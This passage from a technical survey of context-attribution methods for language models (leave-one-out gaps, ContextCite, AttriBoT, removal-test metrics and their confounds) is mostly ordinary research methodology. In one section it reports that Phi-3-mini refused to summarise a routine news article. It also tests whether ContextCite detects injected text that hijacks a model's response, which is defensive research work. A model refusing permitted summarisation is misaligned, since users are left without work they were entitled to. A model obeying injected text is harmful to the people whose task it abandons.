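More copies weaken this advantage. If five sentences give the date, a random deletion removes all five once in 32 tries on average, and a batch of 32 deletions has a 36% chance of never removing all five. The regression would then have no evidence that the date matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions and checking the linear model's predictions against them before trusting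 the scores.

### Making leave-one-out faster

Liu and colleagues look for faster ways to calculate the leave-one-out gap. Their system, AttriBoT, combines three main shortcuts.

The first is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal values for a token don't depend on later tokens. After deleting the 30th sentence, AttriBoT can reuse the stored values for the first 29. This halves the arithmetic in theory, but in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast, with no change to the scores beyond rounding error.

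AttriBoT can also search hierarchically, deleting whole paragraphs first and then testing single sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest gaps. The correlation between a paragraph's gap and the sum of its sentences' gaps was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles.

The last shortcut uses a small model to score the large model's answer. On the same dataset, gaps from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and gaps from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. With all the shortcuts combined, AttriBoT ran more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out, and attribution took about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer.

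High average correlations can hide failures on particular prompts. If two paragraphs give the same date, both have small gaps, and the hierarchical search may discard both before it tests individual sentences. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates first. This is easy for exact copies but harder for differently worded pages that give the same date, and it does nothing about a copy in the model's weights. The small model also probably has fewer facts stored in its weights than the large one, so it may need a page to predict an answer that the large model could give without it.

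### An error guarantee, with a condition

Neither method guarantees how large its errors can be. Liaw and colleagues do prove a guarantee, under an assumption they call stability.

They replace deletion with a gradual version. Each context unit i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully masked), which reduces how much the rest of the text can draw on it. The log-probability of the response is then a smooth function φ(w), which they expand around the full prompt:

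φ(w) = φ(0) + first-order terms + second-order terms + …

The first-order terms give the effect of starting to mask each unit. Higher-order terms describe how that effect changes as masking continues and how units interact. Stability requires the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of order r to be at most α(B)/Bʳ for every positive B, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. High-order terms then shrink quickly, so the algorithm can leave out most of them.

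A single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives the first-order terms for all units at once. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of units, and it calculates the gap exactly for the few units where its estimates look least reliable. To get every error down to about ε, it needs a number of calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. This number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, and halving the error slightly more than doubles it. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the network's internals.

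Stability is a strong assumption. It implies that the sum of the squared gaps stays below a fixed limit however long the prompt is, so only a limited number of units can have large gaps. ContextCite similarly assumes that few sentences matter.

The experimental evidence for stability is thin so far. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, which only one item mentioned. They calculated that item's gap exactly and used the new algorithm for the other eleven. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, but they kept the decisive item in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model is stable when the evidence for the answer is removed, which is the most important case. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and note that testing all twelve items directly may be faster.

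### Keeping a passage as well as deleting it

Two other methods measure the effect of a passage by itself. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes the score of a piece as the larger of two numbers, twice its leave-one-out gap and the log-probability it adds when it is the only piece in the context. Because of the second number, redundant passages can still score high, such as the two pages that both give the library's opening date.

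Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues propose a similar coarse-to-fine search, called TreeFinder, in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*. It combines a necessity score, based on deleting a piece, with a sufficiency score, based on keeping only that piece. On HotpotQA, TreeFinder took 5.72 seconds per question and ContextCite 5.84, while TracLLM took 25.6 seconds and made nearly 300 model calls.

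Reporting the two scores separately would distinguish redundancy from joint dependence, but averaging them can hide the difference. Pirenne and colleagues weight the scores equally in their evaluation. With equal weights, each library page gets 1.94 whether either page alone is enough or the answer needs both.

### When the provider returns only text

All of these methods need the probability of a response that the researcher chooses, but many commercial services return only text. Researchers can instead generate a new response after each deletion and measure how similar it is to the original. The MExGen framework, described in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), offers several functions, called scalarizers, that turn a response into such a number. One compares vectors that encode the meaning of the two texts, and another uses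 a separate model to estimate whether one text follows from the other.

Text-only scores are only a partial substitute for scores from log-probabilities. For news summaries by a small model called DistilBART, the rank correlations between the two kinds of score were 0.43 to 0.58, while those among the text-only scores were 0.68 to 0.95. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available.

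They also asked 88 machine learning practitioners to compare explanations. For one pair, 57% thought a text-only version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose the log-probability version. This preference is evidence of how plausible the explanations seemed to practitioners, not of how faithful they were to the model.

Another option is to score the closed model's answer with an open model, as AttriBoT does with its small models. Liu and colleagues tried this across model families, for instance using a Mistral model to approximate a Llama model's log-probability gaps, and found that accuracy fell somewhat. If the target model is closed, nobody outside the company can measure the loss of accuracy.

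### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with two measures. The top-k drop is the gap from deleting the k highest-scoring units together:

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the top k units)

If method X gives a larger drop than method Y, the units X selects matter more to the probability of the response. For k = 1, no method can give a larger drop than exact leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks the units by that drop.

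The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for many deletions. A researcher deletes random sets of units, records the probability of the response after each deletion, and predicts the ranking of these probabilities by adding up the scores of the units that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and guessing gives an LDS of about 0.

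Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs per response, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better than the other methods in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B.

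They also tested whether ContextCite could find a prompt injection, which is text that someone hides in a document to take control of the model's response. They report that it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. The rate was 90 out of 91 on Llama-3-8B, the largest group, which raises the overall figure. On Phi-3-mini, it was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 computer-optimised ones.

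This test has an advantage over top-k drop and LDS because the researchers know which text they planted, so the correct answer doesn't come from another removal score. But the planted text isn't always the cause of the model's output. In one case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. This counted as a miss, but the model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite may well have found the real reason.

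### What a good score can hide

These measures may detect little. Suppose, for example, that the library prompt contains the two pages with the same date and a notice of opening hours. Either page alone is enough for the answer. The notice contains no date, but its wording adds 0.03 nats to the log-probability of the response whatever else is in the prompt. Leave-one-out then ranks the notice first, because deleting either date page lowers the log-probability by only 0.02 nats.

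By comparison, a ContextCite-style regression on all eight combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives each date page a coefficient of about 3.5 and the notice about 0.4.

| | Leave-one-out | Regression on all combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked first | Opening hours | The two date pages, tied |
| Top-1 drop | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Top-2 drop | 0.05 | 3.88 |
| LDS | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The method that puts the irrelevant notice first scores better on the top-1 drop. The LDS can't distinguish the two methods, because it uses only the order of the probabilities and each method gets a few neighbouring combinations in the wrong order. Only the top-2 drop shows the difference. A researcher who expects redundancy should therefore look at several values of k and be wary of a high LDS reported alone.

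Even perfect results on all of these measures would only show that a method predicts counterfactual dependence, meaning what happens when text is removed. These measures don't test sufficiency directly, although a random deletion will occasionally leave one passage almost alone.

Further removal also cannot test provenance, because two models could respond the same way to every deletion and still copy the date from different pages. ContextCite would give both models the same scores, and neither top-k drop nor LDS would show an error.

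A ranking could also lose a removal test and still be right about where the content came from. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked language models to rank the parts of a document by importance to their own summaries. They compared these self-explanations with removal-based rankings by deleting the top-ranked parts and measuring the effect. The removal-based rankings did better, by a factor of about two for one model when they used log-probabilities. This is a useful finding, but it shows only that the models were worse at predicting the effects of deletion.

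Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that an explanation generally does best when the test uses the same scalarizer it does. The evaluation by Pirenne and colleagues has a related problem. Its "ground truth" is the set of sentences that a greedy search finds best under their own necessity and sufficiency measure, so agreement with it tests the search but not the measure.

### A comparison of four methods, and an odd result

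*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method, TokenShapley, on five datasets and three models. It concludes that top-k drop and LDS tend to favour methods whose scores rest on the same kind of deletion. Three of the datasets give these results for the first two methods:

| Model | Dataset | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
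| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3 8B | TyDiQA | 64.23 | 38.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | HotpotQA | 41.66 | 23.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | CNN/DM | 52.79 | 52.48 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | TyDiQA | 61.66 | 99.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 8B | HotpotQA | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | CNN/DM | 51.86 | 104.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 32B | TyDiQA | 40.89 | 41.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
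| Qwen 3 32B | HotpotQA | 26.51 | 27.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 32B | CNN/DM | 55.90 | 64.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Across all five datasets, ContextCite has the higher LDS in all 15 comparisons, as expected of a method that fits random deletions. AttriBoT has the larger top-1 drop in 12 of the 15. TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations and doesn't score deletions, has the lowest LDS every time. A test based on deletion can't show whether TokenShapley is a poor method or measures something else. The order changed when the same study graded the methods by whether the model still answered correctly and by how stable their rankings were after fine-tuning.

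The three exceptions, where ContextCite has the larger top-1 drop, shouldn't be possible if AttriBoT is exact leave-one-out, as the study's appendix defines it. For any given response, exact leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most, so no other method can produce a larger drop. Yet on TyDiQA with LLaMA 3 8B, ContextCite's drop is larger by 25 nats.

The ContextCite results may have come from different responses or a different way of dividing the text. After five deletions on the same dataset and model, the other three methods all level off between 47 and 52 nats, while ContextCite reaches 126.62. ContextCite's top-1 drops are also nearly the same for LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, although AttriBoT's differ by a factor of two or more. A less likely explanation is that the experiments used AttriBoT's shortcuts and these sometimes missed the most important sentence.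 That would be a large failure, and there is no sign of it on the other models.

The study doesn't explain the discrepancy, so this is a guess. The leave-one-out result is still a useful check on any such table. If another method beats exact leave-one-out at k = 1, the two probably weren't measured on the same thing, and their other scores may not be comparable either. The comparisons for Qwen 3 32B pass this check, and the differences between the two methods there are mostly small.

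The size of the drops also calls for caution. A fall of 40 nats makes a response about 10¹⁷ times less probable. Removing one decisive date in the library example lowered the log-probability by about 5 nats, so averages this large probably include changes in wording across many tokens.

### How researchers gamed removal tests

Removal scores can also get far better without any improvement in the explanations they are meant to test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a classifier from an older generation of models. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

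They targeted ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the highlighted words are removed. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, the highlighted words alone, and texts without those words, which is possible because texts with words missing look different from ordinary texts. They then wrapped the original classifier in a rule that left its output unchanged for complete texts, set the probability of the predicted label to zero when the highlighted words were missing, and set it to one when only the highlighted words were present.

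On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The highlighted words and the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews stayed the same. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick.

One proposed remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts with words removed, so that such inputs are no longer unusual to it. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. They also defeated EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate evaluator trained on incomplete texts, by highlighting words that acted as a code for the label.

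These experiments used small BERT classifiers and a deliberate trick, so they don't show that today's language models have inflated gaps. A detector might also struggle when the missing piece is a whole search result, because a prompt with four results looks much like a prompt with five. But the film-review experiment shows that a model's behaviour on complete texts doesn't constrain its behaviour after a deletion. Removal scores describe a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model treats the shortened prompt much like any other. Neither top-k drop nor LDS checks this, because both measure the model on more shortened prompts.

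## Tests of the removal itself: unnatural inputs, shifted positions and replacements

Deleting the council history from the library prompt removes a date, but it also shortens the prompt, moves later pages to new positions, and may leave the numbering odd. Both the missing date and these other changes can make "In March 1931" less probable, and the gap doesn't distinguish the two effects. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) deletes whole chunks of retrieved text and lists these side effects as confounds. It therefore uses the gap as a continuous score, not as a test of whether a sentence is independent of its evidence.

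### Deleting a passage, or not knowing what it said

"The probability without the passage" can mean the probability that the model gives when the passage is simply absent. It can also mean the probability when some passage stood there but nobody knows what it said. That requires an average over everything that could have stood in its place:

p̄(R) = Σ p(s′ | Q, C without s) × p(R | Q, C with s′ in place of s)

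Here the sum runs over possible replacements s′, each weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method similarly averaged over the values in a column of data.

The distinction matters because people often describe the gap as an amount of information. The pointwise mutual information between a passage and a response is

pmi(s; R) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p̄(R)

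This formula measures how much less surprising the response becomes once the content of the passage is known. The deletion gap replaces p̄(R) in the formula with p(R | Q, C without s). The two quantities agree only if the model gives the response the same probability on the shortened prompt as averaging would, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Bouke's description of the average gap between full and empty context as a pointwise mutual information depends on that agreement.

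Suppose one sentence gives the library's opening date. The answer has probability 0.97 with the sentence and 0.02 after its deletion, a gap of 3.88 nats. A second language model now reads the rest of the prompt and proposes sentences for the empty slot:

| Proposed sentence | Share of proposals | Probability of "In March 1931" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives March 1931 in other words | 10% | 0.97 |
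| Gives a different date | 60% | 0.001 |
| Gives no date | 30% | 0.02 |

The average probability is 0.1036, so the sentence carries ln(0.97 / 0.1036), or 2.24 nats, of information about the answer. Deletion overstates this by 1.64 nats. If every proposal had given a different date, the information would have been 6.88 nats and deletion would have understated it.

The average is also hard to estimate from a small sample. In this example, 94% of it comes from the 10% of proposals that repeat the date. A sample of ten proposals has a 35% chance of containing none of these, and the estimate would then be about 4.9 nats instead of 2.24. Averaging is harder for whole documents, because they have far more possible replacements than single sentences.

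Deletion is still the right choice for some purposes. For example, a search engine could easily have returned one page fewer, and deleting that page shows how the model would have answered in that case.

### What each removal leaves behind

Researchers have several other ways to take a passage away, and each one changes something besides the information.

| Operation | What it preserves | What it leaves behind |
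| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the text | The wording of everything else | A shorter prompt, shifted positions, broken references or numbering |
| Insert a placeholder such as "passage removed" | The order and numbering of the passages | A visible hole |
| Replace each token with a mask symbol | Length and positions | A run of symbols that the model may never have learned to read |
| Block attention to the passage | Length and positions | A stretch of text that the rest of the prompt can't draw on |
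| Insert a neutral or random passage | Length and positions, if the sizes match | New content, which may distract the model or contain a hint |
| Insert a false variant | Length, positions and style | A rival answer |

Broken references are easy to overlook. If the newspaper article begins "Fourteen months later, the town added a reading room", deleting the council history leaves "later" with nothing to refer to. Part of the gap may then come from the broken reference rather than from the loss of the information in the council history.

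*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what has been left out of a text. They do poorly when omissions are unmarked, but marking each one with the words "missing line" improved their performance by 41.9% on average. The suggested reason is that deleted text leaves no position for the model to attend to. If so, a clean deletion is closer to a prompt that never contained the passage, whereas a placeholder may lower the probability of the original answer by making the model hedge or say that evidence is missing.

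A false variant usually gives the largest drop. In the example above, a sentence without a date lowers the log-probability by 3.88 nats and a sentence with the wrong date lowers it by 6.88. The extra 3 nats come from probability moving to the wrong date, so they don't measure support from the original sentence. False variants are more useful for finding out where an answer came from.

### The out-of-distribution objection

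An input is out-of-distribution for a model if it doesn't come from the distribution of the model's training data. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues argued that when deleting information from an input makes it out-of-distribution and the model does worse, we can't tell whether the cause is the loss of information or the unfamiliarity of the input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument needed strengthening. They pointed out that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what causes the drop. But people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and a prediction on an unfamiliar input can depend heavily on random aspects of training, such as the starting weights.

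One example is a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, so every score depends on the model's prediction for an input that never appeared in its training data.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words: deletion, a mask symbol, blocked attention, setting the word's vector to zero, and averaging over replacements from a language model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and used accuracy to gauge how familiar the edited input was. Blocked attention and the mask symbol gave the highest accuracy. With RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

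However, accuracy seems a poor way to judge averaging. If a fluent replacement turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that classifies the new text correctly will be marked wrong against the original label. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the replacements were unnatural.

### Training models to expect missing words

Hase and colleagues proposed adding to each training batch a copy of every example with the same label but most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

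Training on incomplete texts also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues used a random search to find words whose removal would most hurt the model's predictions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Removing those words lowered the model's confidence by 55.78 points with standard training and by 31.62 points with the new training. They take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had strongly influenced the scores. But a model trained on incomplete texts may also learn to use whatever clues remain, and so depend less on any particular word.

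Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way did as well on complete texts as ordinary fine-tuned models. When every word was masked, they did as well as always picking the most common label, while the ordinary models often did worse.

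Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs resembled the model's training data by comparing the model's internal values on those inputs with its values on a validation set. Masked inputs passed this test consistently only when the model had received the new training. Passing doesn't prove the resemblance, but it is more direct evidence than accuracy. The method relies on models that have already had some training with a mask symbol, and Madsen and colleagues left extending it to models that generate text from left to right for later work.

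Hooker and colleagues had tried a more drastic remedy with image classifiers. From every image in the dataset, they removed the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, then trained a new model on what remained and measured how much its accuracy fell. Later researchers did the same with words. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so the gaps are no longer unusual. But if its accuracy holds up, the method may have picked unimportant words, or it may have picked the right ones while other words carried the same information. In the library example, a perfect explanation could point to the date in the council history, and a retrained model would learn to use the date on the website instead.

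According to Madsen and colleagues, later work solved this by recalculating the importance scores after each round of removal, so that the second copy of the information can be ranked highest and removed next. But the retrained model still isn't the one people wanted to explain, and the choice of which words to remove can leak the correct label. For instance, if the method always removes enthusiastic adjectives from good reviews, their absence may become a clue that a review is good.

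### Removing part of a word's representation

Instead of removing whole words, Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. For a word with an importance of 0.8, their version of comprehensiveness sets about 80% of the numbers to zero, and their version of sufficiency sets about 20% to zero.

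Soft comprehensiveness rated a real explanation above random scores 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions did better, but choosing at random would give 50% if ties were rare.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a later version of these measures, which keeps or zeroes each word's whole vector. An explanation with higher average scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so it looks better regardless of which words it highlights. With a Llama model on film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20 and got 0.086 to 0.089.

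Huang and Chan fix this by raising all the importance scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, but on Llama they still beat three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan also propose a variant that holds attention fixed at its values for the original text, so that the output changes mainly because content is missing and less because attention has shifted. They acknowledge that vectors edited in these ways may still be unlike any natural text.

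### Current models: a missing word and a missing page

The 2021 advice to use blocked attention or a mask symbol was based on models in the BERT family, which learn to fill in masked words during pretraining. Most chat models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from the preceding text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested a small decoder, Gemma-2b. They counted an edited film review as unfamiliar if its surprisal under the model was higher than that of 99% of the original reviews, so about 1% of unedited reviews would also count as unfamiliar. They edited between 10% and 50% of the words in each review, and the ranges below cover three ways of choosing those words.

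| Edit | Unfamiliar to the instruction-tuned model | Unfamiliar to the model fine-tuned on reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement words from another model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask symbol | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to the chat models people use, the mask symbol was among the worst options. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that such models are more robust to odd text, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect it. The replacement words read naturally, but they weren't neutral, because the other model chose them to reverse the review's verdict.

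In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the choice of removal method affects the conclusions. For seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They calculated how often the explanation's selection beat 50 random ones of the same size.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2's attention weights beat 86.4% of the random selections under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. Qwen 2.5's scored about 77% under both. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's scored higher under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%), perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it so badly. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold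 that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

These are severe edits to single words, and deleting a whole page may be much milder. Nobody would write text with every fifth word missing, but an ordinary search could have produced a prompt that lacks the third of five results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives some indirect support for this, finding that the median agreement between models' removal scores is 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words. The difference could arise because each model reacts to broken text in its own way, although single words probably also have smaller effects that are harder to measure.

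None of these studies applies a familiarity test like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's to prompts with a whole passage missing, so the case for deleting passages is reasonable but not yet backed by direct measurement. Deletion is probably most likely to leave unnatural text when the passages refer to each other or when the deleted passage is an arbitrary block from the middle of a document.

### Subtracting a matched control

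A researcher can estimate the side effects of removal by also removing something irrelevant. The control, c, should be about as long as the passage of interest, s, sit in a similar position and undergo the same kind of removal. The specific gap is then

gap(s) − gap(c) = log p(R | Q, C without c) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

The full prompt no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the subtraction compares two similarly damaged prompts, only one of which is missing the passage of interest.

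Suppose "In March 1931" has probability 0.90 with the full prompt. Deleting an equally long page about the town's swimming pool lowers it to 0.60, so the control gap is 0.41 nats.

| Deleted page | Probability of the answer | Gap | Gap minus control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council history | 0.02 | 3.81 | 3.40 |
| Newspaper article | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The council history hardly changes, but more than two-thirds of the newspaper article's gap also appears when someone deletes a page about swimming.

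Lan and colleagues use the same subtraction for medical images, but they measure the margin over the strongest wrong answer instead of the log-probability. They define target specificity as the drop in the margin from masking the relevant region minus the drop from masking a random region of the same area. In one test, they filled each masked region with texture from its surroundings. For a model trained to imitate a larger one, masking the lesion lowered the margin by 0.746, while masking a random region raised it by 0.032. The specificity is 0.746 − (−0.032), or 0.778.

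The control made almost no difference there, but it made a large one for questions about surgical instruments. The imitation-trained model answered 72.67% of these correctly on intact images. Masking the instruments lowered its accuracy by 36.00 percentage points, but masking a random region of the same size lowered it by 21.34, so 14.66 points of the drop were specific to the instruments. A model with extra training to depend on the relevant region lost 39.33 points when the instruments were masked, 3.33 more than the imitation-trained model. Subtracting each model's control drop reduces that difference to 1.67 points.

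A single control can mislead. If the swimming-pool page was distracting the model, deleting it would raise the probability of the answer and make every other page look more important. A page chosen at random might also contain some of the evidence. Basu and Chakraborty use many random controls, which shows how much the side effects vary. In a related test on written reasoning, they report a case where removing the selected steps gave a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but the selection beat only 19% of random ones.

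Subtracting a control can't correct for redundancy, because the control doesn't show whether the model could still get the date from a second page. It also can't remove side effects that occur only when the target is removed, such as leaving the newspaper's "later" with nothing to refer back to.

Lan and colleagues' results suggest how large such effects can be. When they covered the masked regions with blank patches, specificity was 2.023 with the extra training and 0.786 without it. When they filled the regions with surrounding texture instead, the figures were 1.200 and 0.778. The extra training used blank patches, and it may have partly taught the model to react to a blank patch over a lesion. That seems more likely than the texture simply hiding the lesions less well, because the imitation-trained model's score barely changed. Subtracting the response to random patches didn't remove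 this reaction, which became visible only when the removal method changed. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal methods for text as well, and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the result.

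## Experiments with planted or duplicated evidence

Trying a second removal method can expose side effects, but it can't show whether the largest gap falls on the right text. To check that, researchers need prompts where they already know where the evidence is, because they planted it or because people marked it.

### Evidence in one place

The gap works well when a single passage holds the answer. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small language models (10.7 million parameters) on artificial prompts made of 32 short blocks. Each block stores a key and its value, and the prompt ends with a query for the value of one key. Allchin removed a block by masking attention to it at every layer.

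Masking the right block changed 98% of the correct answers, while masking another block at random changed none. Overwriting the record with filler gave the same result as masking in all 200 examples that Allchin compared. Masking also identified the right sentence 92% of the time in ordinary text, where a pretrained model was given 16 sentences with a substitute answer planted in them so that it couldn't answer from memory.

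Removal can also find several pieces of evidence that the answer depends on together. In another of Allchin's tasks, the queried record points to a second record, which points to a third, which holds the value. Allchin kept only the three blocks whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the answer, and four separately trained models then answered correctly 98% to 99% of the time. When Allchin instead kept the three blocks with the most attention, accuracy ranged from 41% to 98%, depending on the model and on how Allchin combined the attention weights.

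### Facts that a document repeats

Real documents often state a fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark question about the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". Annotators marked a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the same number, 92%, also appears in that page's text and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

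Yuan and colleagues used the language model Claude to look for such copies for 154 questions about long PDFs. It found one outside the marked evidence for 19.5% of the questions. Two people rechecked a sample and found that Claude's errors were mostly missed copies, so the true share may be closer to a third. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one.

They then tested how answers change when the marked evidence is removed but a copy remains. They gave the models six-page inputs and covered text or charts with grey boxes. For the one text-only model, they replaced the lines with a placeholder. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct.

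| Model | Repeated fact, marked place masked | Repeated fact, all known places masked | Unrepeated fact, marked place masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

For 41% to 56% of the repeated facts, masking the marked place left the answer unchanged, but masking every known place changed it. In these cases, a test that masks only the marked place would correctly show that the answer didn't need that chart or sentence, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the answer didn't need the document. Masking random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers, so the amount of the page masked doesn't explain the result.

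There were only 25 to 32 repeated facts per model, but even the lowest confidence limit for this effect was above 22 percentage points. The unrepeated facts were an imperfect control, because when Yuan and colleagues examined the answers that survived masking there, they often found the fact still visible somewhere their text search had missed. After they excluded questions that GPT-6.1 Sol could answer without the document, this explained 14 of its 19 remaining cases. Undetected copies would also let some answers in the middle column survive masking, so the effect of redundancy may be larger than the table suggests.

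The experiment counts correct answers, a coarser measure than a log-probability gap, so masking the chart on page 7 may have made "92" somewhat less probable without changing the answer. But Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. ContextCite scores each block by fitting a regression to random removals. With a copy present, the marked block scored about a third as much as it did for an unrepeated fact, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The regression divided the score among the copies, which together received about as much as the single block did for an unrepeated fact.

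Duplicated evidence can also bias the benchmarks used to compare methods. DocAttriBench chose its correct evidence by masking one page element at a time and keeping the one whose loss most raised the perplexity of the answer, then filtered out ambiguous cases. The rise in perplexity is the log-probability gap per token on another scale. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, DocAttriBench retained 68% of those whose evidence had no copy but only 37% of those whose evidence had one. Yuan and colleagues didn't have the filtering records, so this is only an association. If the filter is the cause, the benchmark leaves out many of the questions on which single removals work worst.

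### How often a single deletion is enough

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, studied 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence. Their models choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The researchers deleted each unit alone, deleted all the marked units together, and kept only the marked units. They then sorted the questions, putting each one in the first class that fitted:

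1. **One unit matters.** Deleting some single marked unit lowers the probability of the chosen answer by at least 0.05.
2. **Only the whole set matters.** No single marked unit has that effect, but deleting all of them together does.
3. **Evidence also lies elsewhere.** Deleting all the marked units changes the probability by less than 0.05. The marked units alone still give the answer at least half its original probability, and deleting the whole document changes the answer.
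4. **The document isn't needed.** This class takes the remaining questions, most of which the model can answer without the document.

With the model Gemma-4-31B-it, the unit that leave-one-out ranked first matched the human markings on 62.9% of all questions. The researchers' method, also called Jevidence, reached 88.9%. It beat leave-one-out by 4.6 points on questions where one unit matters and by 34 to 42 points in the other three classes.

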